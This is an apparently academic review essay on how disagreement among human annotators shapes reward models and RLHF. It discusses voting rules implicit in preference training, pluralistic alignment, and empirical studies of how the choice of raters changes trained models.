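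A developer can address some disagreements by discarding errors, rewriting instructions and supplying missing context. But if people understand an answer the same way and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, better data collection won't remove the disagreement.

Existing datasets only partly separate these causes. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that more work is needed to tell sincere beliefs from error, poor task design and low-quality items. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, but inspected their answers before deciding whether to remove them, which lowers the risk of discarding a sincere minority view.

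Even a clear link between people's beliefs and their ratings doesn't show why the ratings differ. In the study by Sap and colleagues, people with high scores for racist beliefs may have failed to notice the prejudice in a post, which would be a difference in reading, or they may have noticed it and not minded, which would be a difference in values. Either explanation would produce the same correlation.

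A study could separate the causes of disagreement by having everyone rate the same answers and checking one cause at a time. To detect errors, researchers would repeat some answers a few weeks later and check whether raters judged them differently. They would also give a random half of the raters more precise instructions. If those raters disagreed with each other less than the other half did, the original wording had caused some of the disagreement. Raters would also explain in a sentence what they took each answer to mean, so that researchers could compare people who had read it the same way. Any disagreement that remained after these checks would probably reflect values, especially if beliefs that raters had reported beforehand predicted it.

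People in such a study may remember their earlier ratings, and having to explain an answer may change how they judge it. The study would also cost much more than ordinary annotation, but parts of the design already exist. DICES has the shared conversations, Sap and colleagues used belief questionnaires, and PRISM's participants wrote comments on their conversations.

### What a quota can and can't do

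The most robust finding is that people within any demographic group differ from one another far more than the groups' averages do. At least in the United States, people's beliefs about the subject often predict their judgments better than their demographic identity does. Cultural background has a small effect in several datasets, but researchers have not fully separated it from differences in how raters were recruited and which items they rated.

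The effects of race, gender and sexuality depend much more on topic. Race mattered slightly for anti-Black posts and not detectably for posts in African American English. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. Overall agreement also varies. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on 36% of posts in a dataset about violence but on only 1.9% in the hate speech data from Sap and colleagues. Both datasets had about six annotators per post and a five-point scale. Some of that difference comes from recruitment, since Sap and colleagues sought annotators with opposing politics.

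Recruiting by demographic quota therefore makes sense if the aim is to estimate group averages or to find answers that one group objects to, but it only works with enough people in each group. In the invented example, most of group B considered the answer safe, but a panel of three people from group B would still vote it unsafe 43% of the time. One or two raters from a minority can't represent everyone who shares their background, and their demographic category only roughly indicates what they have lived through.

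Large panels are expensive, so a developer could reserve them for answers that groups seem likely to judge differently. Saakyan and colleagues found that a trained language model could help identify culturally sensitive items, but that models were unreliable at supplying ratings for missing cultures. They recommend recruiting across cultural quadrants as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, and using country of birth or longest residence when nothing better is available. Ali and colleagues used ratings from the United States and Germany to examine how much a different mix of raters would change the finished model.

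A quota is a poor way to get a variety of opinions, because it balances only the characteristics the recruiter chose. On the anti-Black posts, political leaning accounted for about 14% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, compared with 1% for race. A company that balanced its raters by race but not by politics could still end up with a one-sided panel.

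## What happens to disagreement when judgements are combined?

Even a well-chosen panel will disagree about some answers, but the training procedure must still give each answer one score. Any procedure that does this acts as a voting rule. AI developers have therefore adopted a voting rule, mostly without intending to. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, can be used to work out which rule it is.

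### The election inside a reward model

Suppose annotators rank three replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation. Reply A is blunt, B is warm, and C is warm but rambling. Of the annotators, 60% like bluntness and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% can't stand it and rank them B, C, A. So A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the average win rates are:

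- A: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60
- B: (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70
- C: (0.40 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.20

B wins, although 60% of the annotators rank A first. If they had compared only A and B, A would have won. Including C, which nobody ranks first, changes the result.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives the same order. With A's reward set at 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three results, and the best fit misses each by about 18 percentage points. This error reverses the winner between A and B, because the fitted rewards predict that B wins 58% of the time when it actually wins 40%.

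Ranking options by their average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward training follows this rule whenever there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the standard she applied. The theorem assumes that developers choose pairs of answers uniformly at random, have unlimited data and can assign any reward to each answer.

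Actual training departs from these assumptions, and each departure can change the winner. Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool of candidates. In the example, B then wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A wins if C makes up less. If a language model keeps producing paraphrases of C, the rambling reply, B could therefore win without any annotator changing her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates.

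Rewards are also constrained, because a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, training can rank one answer above another even if every annotator prefers the second. So reply C could in principle end up above B. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

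Developers can also change the rule before training starts. Many take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners, a step that looks like data cleaning. Training this way produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first, which reverses the earlier result.

It is unclear which reply should win. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select such an option as a known flaw of the Borda count. But 40% of the annotators rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with strong but narrower support, which critics see as a preference for blandness. If bluntness hurts the 40% and the others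 only mildly prefer it, B is the better reply, but the rankings don't show how strongly the annotators feel.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If more than a third of A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.60 and A would win. A contractor working alone rarely knows enough about other people's votes to try this, but an organised group of users might.

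### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training gives every customer's comparisons the same weight, however much is at stake for that person, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

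More data of this kind wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people. They also show that ordinary training gets the order right when opinions scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, as they might if disagreement were just noise. That condition fails for the grant, which matters far more to some students than to others.

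In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much utility people could lose. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any model could achieve by the average utility of the model an alignment method produces. The method's distortion is this ratio for the population where it is largest. A distortion of 2 means that some population could get only half the average utility available to it.

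Their theorems assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, on a scale that is comparable across people. Each person then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities times a number s in place of the rewards. The higher s is, the more closely choices follow utilities. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and an unlimited number of comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

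(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

When s is 5, this limit is about 2.5. A population near this limit might have 20% who value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and 80% who value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The first group chooses the special answer 99% of the time, which is close to the maximum, while the second group votes against it 62% of the time despite having only a slight preference. Every answer then wins about half of its comparisons, so the votes don't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

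RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when s is 5. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with s. That result relies on annotators comparing answers very different from those the starting model usually gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared answers match the model's usual ones. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. These figures describe populations constructed to be difficult, so they don't measure how much value existing chatbots lose.

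Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in every setting studied. It replaces the single reward with a search for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any rival model that stays equally close to the starting model. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it chooses reply A in the example, because A beats both alternatives. Sometimes majority preferences form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the method then gives each answer some of the time. Its guarantee limits the worst loss, but a mild majority preference can still override a strong minority one.

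An improvement that takes less effort is to collect slightly more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of voter a population contains, and that the time someone takes to choose can show how strongly they feel.

### Keeping several opinions in the model

Developers can try to keep the disagreement instead of looking for a better single score. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, the system picks matching annotators from the dataset, and their predicted labels determine the verdict. The developer therefore has to state whose views count, a choice that ordinary training leaves implicit.

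The jury method works only as well as it predicts each juror's ratings. Demographics are a poor guide to those ratings, so each potential juror must have labelled many items. Developers also need data that records who gave each answer. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several people's answers into one label.

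Reward distributions need no record of who said what. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. Ideally, a reply that some people love and others hate gets a wide range, while one that everybody finds tolerable gets a narrow one.

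The researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did so on 13% when the researchers judged answers by the bottom 1% of the range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But when they judged answers by the average of the range, the new model preferred the harmful answer on 32% of the prompts, more often than the ordinary model. The benefit depended on combining the ranges with cautious scoring, and scoring this cautiously lets a small share of objections get an answer rejected. The width of a range also doesn't show who objects or why.

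A third approach is to train several reward models and give each a weight. For the three replies, a model that ranks them A, B, C with a weight of 60% and another that ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 40% together reproduce every vote exactly. Developers often build such mixtures by sorting annotators into groups, but Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models directly to the observed split. If the chatbot then picks a reward model at random for each conversation, the overall mix of answers matches the population, but a user who hates bluntness still gets the blunt reply 60% of the time.

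Personalisation avoids that mismatch by learning which answers a particular user likes. No single user rates enough answers to train a whole reward model, so developers typically adjust a shared model using a few numbers that describe the user, estimated from a handful of their choices. But people may then hear mostly what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle disputes about answers that affect someone other than the user, such as a joke about a group the user doesn't belong to.

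### Protecting the worst-served group

Max-min training chooses the answer that gives the worst-served group as much as possible. Return to the admissions chatbot, and suppose that mentioning the grant now costs the majority more, perhaps because it crowds out advice they need. Answer X leaves the grant out and Y includes it. The high-income 80% value X at 1.0 and Y at 0.7, while the low-income 20% value X at 0 and Y at 0.6. The averages are:

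- X: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- Y: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68

Averaging picks X. Max-min compares only the lowest group values, 0 for X and 0.6 for Y, so it picks Y. With Y instead of X, each person in the majority loses 0.3 and each person in the minority gains 0.6, but the majority is four times as large, so the average falls by 0.12.

Averaging would also choose Y if the low-income group made up more than a third of users. Group size makes no difference to max-min, which would choose Y even if only 1% of users needed the grant, although average value would then be about 0.29 lower than under X. Max-min also lets whoever defines the groups decide the outcome. If the developer grouped users by age instead of income, and both age groups had the same mix of incomes, each group would value X at 0.80 and Y at 0.68, so max-min would choose X.

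Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so each group's reward model has no natural zero. To say that one group is worse off than another, developers need ratings on a shared scale or an assumption that puts the groups' rewards on one.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means training or designing AI to respect differing values instead of a single averaged set. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three versions, with the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the model covers the range of views that people support, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and keeping current access for cars. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully follows a stated perspective, for example by giving priority to people with limited mobility. Under distributional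 pluralism, its answers match how often people hold each view, so if 50% want broad expansion, about half of its answers recommend it.

A model can cover three views without reflecting how common each one is, and a model that matches the share of people who hold each view may still handle a particular perspective badly. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate aim, because a model that predicts what one user likes may not represent disagreement among many people.

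They also insist that developers say whose views the model should represent. In one of their invented examples, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two rates. Its overall share is 50%, which matches the population, but it misrepresents both groups.

### Disagreement as an end in itself

Most people who argue for keeping disagreement between annotators say that it makes models safer or more accurate. Xu and colleagues argue that it should also be treated as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*), because it embodies the variety of human values and chatbots now influence people's decisions and political beliefs. They describe how language researchers first treated disagreement as noise, then as a signal that could improve a model. A dataset that replaces disagreement with one label creates an artificial consensus. They want developers to publish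 each annotator's judgements, recruit people who reflect the intended users, and collect ratings and written responses alongside comparisons.

The argument for preserving disagreement is stronger in some cases than in others. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with two examples from a preference dataset. In one, annotators disagree over whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. In the other, they disagree over whether a list of blue cocktails should begin with a cheerful introduction. Preserving the first disagreement respects people who hold different views on a serious question. Losing the second seems to matter only because some users would be less satisfied, which is a practical reason to keep it. The paper argues a position and reports no new experiments, and several of its best points are also practical. For example, it cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that training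 on merged labels rewards a model for being decisive as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

### Hidden consensus in Malaysia

Some apparent disagreement comes from making people choose between answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Malaysia, where people can reasonably date independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They used a language model to turn topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts into prompts, then generated three answers to each prompt with a set of models. For each prompt, three people randomly assigned from a group of 20 Malaysians marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers or none. The final dataset had 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

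On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A procedure that kept only the most popular answer would discard the second answer. Chua and colleagues call such discarded answers "hidden consensus" and argue that choosing a single winner measures which answer is most popular, not which answers are acceptable.

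The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all the answers. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. All three participants accepted at least two of the same answers on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly above the 18% expected under the same assumption. Answers tied for most popular on 44 prompts, so the researchers' counts of how often each answer won depend partly on how they broke ties.

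Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, and they describe their study as a diagnostic test, not a survey of Malaysian opinion. A reward model would give the runner-up a lower score rather than delete it, and whether that answer then disappeared would depend on how strongly the next stage of training favoured high scores. The study's most useful contribution is its rating format. When people must choose one answer, they reject the other even if they find it perfectly acceptable. Asking whether each answer is acceptable is an easy way to find out when this has happened.

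### When disagreement is error

Keeping every disagreement would also keep people's mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If annotators count how often the name Susan appears in a document, there is one correct number and any disagreement is noise. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they must draw on their own beliefs and experiences, so disagreement carries information. Classifying images falls in between, since clear guidelines settle most cases but some pictures are ambiguous.

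Forcing agreement on a subjective task can make the data worse. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers whose rules for classifying television violence were so strict that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed with each other, though few viewers would have shared their judgement. Kraus and Kroll also reject treating every answer as equally valid, because subjective tasks also get careless answers.

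Error seems to account for the smaller part of disagreement in preference data. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two datasets by Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. This counts against discarding all minority votes. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably separate error from genuine disagreement. The methods that preserve disagreement don't separate them by themselves, because a reward distribution widens whether people hold different values or some of them clicked at random.

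### Preferences a model shouldn't serve

Some sincere preferences are objectionable, such as the greater tolerance for anti-Black posts among people with racist beliefs. A mixture of reward models could give those people their own reward model, and max-min training could let them block an answer that everyone else wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about ignoring low-income students, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

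No rule that works only from votes or utilities can fix this. A fifth of users who need information about a grant and a fifth who enjoy racist jokes can produce the same numbers. Someone has to judge the content of the preference, using reasons that don't come from those numbers. Chua and colleagues accept this when they say that an answer must be acceptable from a "legitimate" point of view, and that a less popular answer isn't always valid. They don't say who should decide what is legitimate.

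This objection applies more to acting on a preference than to recording it. A developer can keep the votes of people who found a racist post harmless, learn from them how common that view is, and still refuse to train a chatbot to share it. The developer would then overrule those people openly. Merging the labels hides their view and the decision to reject it. It also hides the views of the students who needed the grant.

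### Giving one answer

A chatbot must eventually reply, so critics can fairly ask how a record of disagreement helps. One reply can often include several views. If a user asks about car-free streets, a model can set out the main positions and explain why their supporters disagree, or ask what matters most to the user. Doing this for every question would make replies long and evasive, though, and sometimes the model has to choose one option. It has to answer the panicking speaker in some tone, and it has to either explain how to make a dangerous substance or refuse.

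For such cases, Xu and colleagues point to the courts. Judges who disagree still issue one binding ruling by majority vote, but they also publish dissenting opinions that later judges can draw on. A developer could train a model to give one answer while keeping a record of how the annotators split and why. The minority would still get an answer it didn't want, but it could challenge the decision, and the developer could revisit the case without collecting all the judgements again.

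## Does changing who gives the feedback change the model?

Training on different people's feedback produces different models, but the differences in the most direct experiment were small. Most studies of annotators examine only the ratings, so they can't show whether a difference between two groups' ratings carries over to the trained model. The effect also depends on which answers people rate and on what the model has already learned.

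### The same answers, rated by different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traced how people's ratings affected the finished model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five prompt–response pairs on gender-related topics from a pool of 1,761. About three people rated each pair. They used five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (how well the answer recognised the user's feelings), which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, or to promote equality.

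Some groups rated these answers differently. The paper reports that men found them 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure compares odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man would have about a 45% chance. Likewise, if a white participant had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a Black participant would have about a 59% chance, and if a liberal had a 50% chance of doing so, a conservative would have about a 56% chance. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five scales.

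The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on women's toxicity ratings, for example, and another on the same number of men's. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers that the trained models gave. It scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. These are the differences across the seven models:

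| Feedback compared | Quality graded | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' increased the number of answers counted as emotionally aware by about five in every 100. Other choices mattered more. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. When the researchers trained for emotional awareness and low toxicity at once, direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowered toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020. The choice of algorithm therefore affected toxicity about four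 times as much as the choice between women's and men's ratings.

All three group differences were statistically significant, but the seven models learned from the same raters, so the test shows only that the differences recur across models. A new sample of raters might not produce them. The study had only 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings on each scale, and people within every group disagreed a lot. Agreement within groups on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A comparison between randomly chosen groups, like the control that Orlikowski and colleagues used when predicting labels, would have shown how large a gap can arise by chance.

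The direction of the results is also puzzling, because conservative and Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Uniformly higher ratings would not explain this, since DPO learns from which of two answers people rated higher, and adding a point to all of one group's ratings would leave that order unchanged. Unless the gap is chance, the groups probably ranked some answers differently. Alternatively, generous raters may have given so many answers the same high mark that fewer useful pairs remained for training, even with equal numbers of ratings.

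### The grader has a standard too

The scores also depend on what GPT-4o-mini counts as emotional awareness. Suppose one group finds it in a reply that names the speaker's panic, while another finds it in a reply that calmly suggests a practice run. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to replies with words about feelings, the model trained on the first group's ratings will score higher, even if each group prefers the model trained on its own. GPT-4o-mini learned its standard partly from human feedback. If the people who gave that feedback judged emotional awareness much as white liberals do, its scores would favour models trained on feedback from white and liberal raters.

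Ali and colleagues checked the grader against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. This makes large effects, such as the fall in toxicity after training, more credible, but it gives less support to a gap of five answers in 100, because the grader and the experts disagreed on 15 in 100. Random errors would only make a real gap harder to detect, but errors that favoured one group's style could produce the whole gap. The paper doesn't report how well the grader agrees with Black participants compared with white ones, or with conservatives compared with liberals.

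The toxicity scores are somewhat easier to trust, because the grader received a definition much like the one participants saw, covering rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups, though people can still disagree about what is rude. The results support the claim that feedback from different groups produces measurably different models. They don't establish that feedback from liberal or white participants makes a model more emotionally aware, since that would require a standard that all the groups accept. In a fairer test, people from every group would judge the finished models' answers without knowing whose ratings had trained each model.

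### Keeping disagreement or keeping data?

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. Participants had disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the choice of method affected most of the data. The researchers report the toxicity results but not the size of each training set, so the sizes below are approximations inferred from the study's design.

| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings or labels left | Change in toxicity |
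|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average them | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that preserving disagreement works about 53% better than majority voting and nearly six times as well as requiring consensus. But the model that learned from every rating had three times as many examples as the majority-vote model and about 20 times as many as the consensus model. The researchers could have tested whether the extra data explained the difference by randomly deleting ratings until every training set was the same size. They also found that five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198, but they made the yes-or-no version by dropping all the neutral ratings, which left it with fewer examples.

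The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many labels. It also did much better than majority voting with the same number. The reason may be how each rule handles two or three ratings on a five-point scale. Suppose one person strongly disagrees that an answer is toxic (1), another disagrees (2) and a third strongly agrees (5). No rating has a majority, so the researchers' majority-vote rule picks one at random. The average is 2.67, which rounds to 3 and reflects all three opinions. When only two people rated an answer, every disagreement was a tie, so the majority vote was also a random choice. This would explain why majority voting and random selection produced such similar results.

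Averaging, however, doesn't preserve disagreement. Two people who both choose 3 produce the same label as two who choose 1 and 5. Its success suggests that the model benefited from using everyone's ratings to estimate how toxic an answer was, and that information about how people differed would have added little. This still supports part of the paper's argument, because dissenting ratings contained useful information that majority voting discarded.

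The experiment can't show whether preserving disagreement among raters serves minorities better, because its only outcome measure was toxicity as judged by one grader. A model could become less toxic by that standard while ignoring everything that a minority of raters cared about. Ali and colleagues say that inclusive methods improve safety, but they measured only safety, not inclusiveness.

### When all the options are alike

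The answers in that study ranged from patriarchal to egalitarian because the researchers had asked for variety. A developer who collects several answers from one chatbot usually gets much less variety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If the chatbot offers only secular replies, religious annotators can pick the warmest or the shortest, but they can't show that they wanted a religious one, no matter how many of them the developer recruits.

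To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as a wedding toast or advice on talking to a parent, and chose one of four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in values, and the fourth was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The main analysis used the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within each country but differed little between countries.

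The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, which contained only 41% of the people. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure makes the mismatch look more certain than it is. It excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That left only about three choices to determine a typical American's position on each scale, whereas each model's score averaged its answers to all the relevant requests. With so few choices, chance alone would spread people widely across both scales. If everyone chose at random among the other three answers, about 40% would still score at or above the midpoint on both. The survey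 therefore doesn't reliably show how many people the models fail to represent.

The evidence is firmer that the models rarely offered some kinds of answer. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, didn't consistently widen the range of values in the answers.

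The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Normally, a model writes each answer without seeing the others, so its most typical answer can turn up four times in different words. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four together and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". This instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. It didn't mention either scale, so the model could evidently produce such answers but seldom did by default.

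They tested whether training could use the extra variety. Working with prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always chose the most traditional answer, and repeated this for the other three values. They then trained two Llama models on the choices and counted how often the trained model's answer fitted the target value better than the original model's. A result of 50% would mean no change. With DPO and traditional values, the smaller model scored:

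- 49% when one model had written the answers separately
- 56% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models
- 81% when one model had written four varied answers together

Variety within each set helped more than adding 20 other models. Training on varied answers gave results between 55% and 96% across all the values and the methods that changed the model's parameters. Gains were smallest for secular values, which the models already favoured. Showing the smaller model a few chosen answers in its prompt, without changing its parameters, did not move it towards survival values.

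GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from a perfectly consistent annotator. Real annotators are less consistent and care about more than one value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy only on these two scales. The remedy also relies on the model to produce diverse values, so any view the model doesn't generate will still be missing.

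The researchers used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They told annotators to go by their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, almost the reverse of the instructions for InstructGPT. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how opinions divide on a single answer. Recruiting a representative sample was still difficult. All annotators had to know some English, 69% of those in India were men, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

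### What earlier training has already settled

A model has normally been through pretraining and supervised training on example replies before anyone compares its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when a model's expressed values change after pretraining. They repeatedly paused the training of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to ask them 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral.

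Supervised training had a large effect, and its direction depended on the choice of examples. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3.5, about 72% of the sampled replies were neutral. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, leans towards supportive replies. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca instead barely raised the share of neutral replies, but it raised the share supporting immigration by 15 points. The creators of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not plan these effects on values.

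Preference training then had much less effect on most topics. The researchers used three training algorithms and two popular datasets, one with comparisons by Anthropic's crowd workers and the other with judgements by GPT-4. No shift on abortion exceeded 13 points, but on climate change one algorithm raised the share of supporting replies by 27 points and another by 20, so the researchers' description of the shifts as minimal fits climate change less well. Both increases were larger than Alpaca's effect on the model's support for immigration.

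Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small shifts to the answer pairs, in which the winning and losing answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. This matches the problem Zhang and colleagues found, and it limits how much changing the annotators can change the model. For example, if both replies about immigration are neutral, supporters and opponents of immigration can only teach the model which one reads better.

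To test the explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and always marked the same side as the winner. DPO now moved the small Llama model strongly towards support for immigration when the supporting side won, but only part of the way towards opposition when the opposing side won. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in the original RLHF recipe, changed the share of supporting replies by at most two percentage points in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the supervised model, and lowering β, which sets the strength of that penalty, allowed larger shifts. If the penalty is strong enough, a developer can collect very different judgements and still get nearly the same model.

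Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, but it also seems to influence how a model interprets feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The researchers scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, then used psycholinguistic methods to identify the values behind the highest and lowest scores. The Llama and Gemma reward models had different value biases, which the researchers traced to the probabilities that the underlying pretrained models gave to different words.

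The biases appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. Two companies could therefore collect the same votes from the same people and get reward models with different values. The votes cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a reward model will later score, and for the rest it presumably relies on associations from the language model it was built on.

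The choice of people can still matter, but these results suggest involving them earlier. Models trained on WildChat picked up GPT-3.5's caution, so a company that trains on such conversations may settle much of its model's stance before its own annotators compare any replies. Asking a varied group to write or choose the example replies might have more effect than asking the same group to rank finished answers. Zhang and colleagues' work offers some support for this. Supervised training on the most traditional answer from each varied set produced models whose replies were more traditional than the original model's about 70% of the time. However, GPT-4o chose those answers, and nobody in these studies gave the job to groups of people with different backgrounds.

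## When does first-hand experience count as expertise?

People who have lived through a situation sometimes know things about it that outsiders don't. A developer who gives everyone's judgements equal weight will usually miss this knowledge, because outsiders will outvote the people who have it. The argument for giving those people's judgements more weight comes from standpoint theory, which grew out of feminist philosophy. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) apply it to RLHF in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*. They explain that feminist philosophers first observed that established ways of producing knowledge disadvantaged women. Thinkers such as Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway then rejected the ideal of a detached observer with no position of their own, and emphasised the insights of people on the margins of society.

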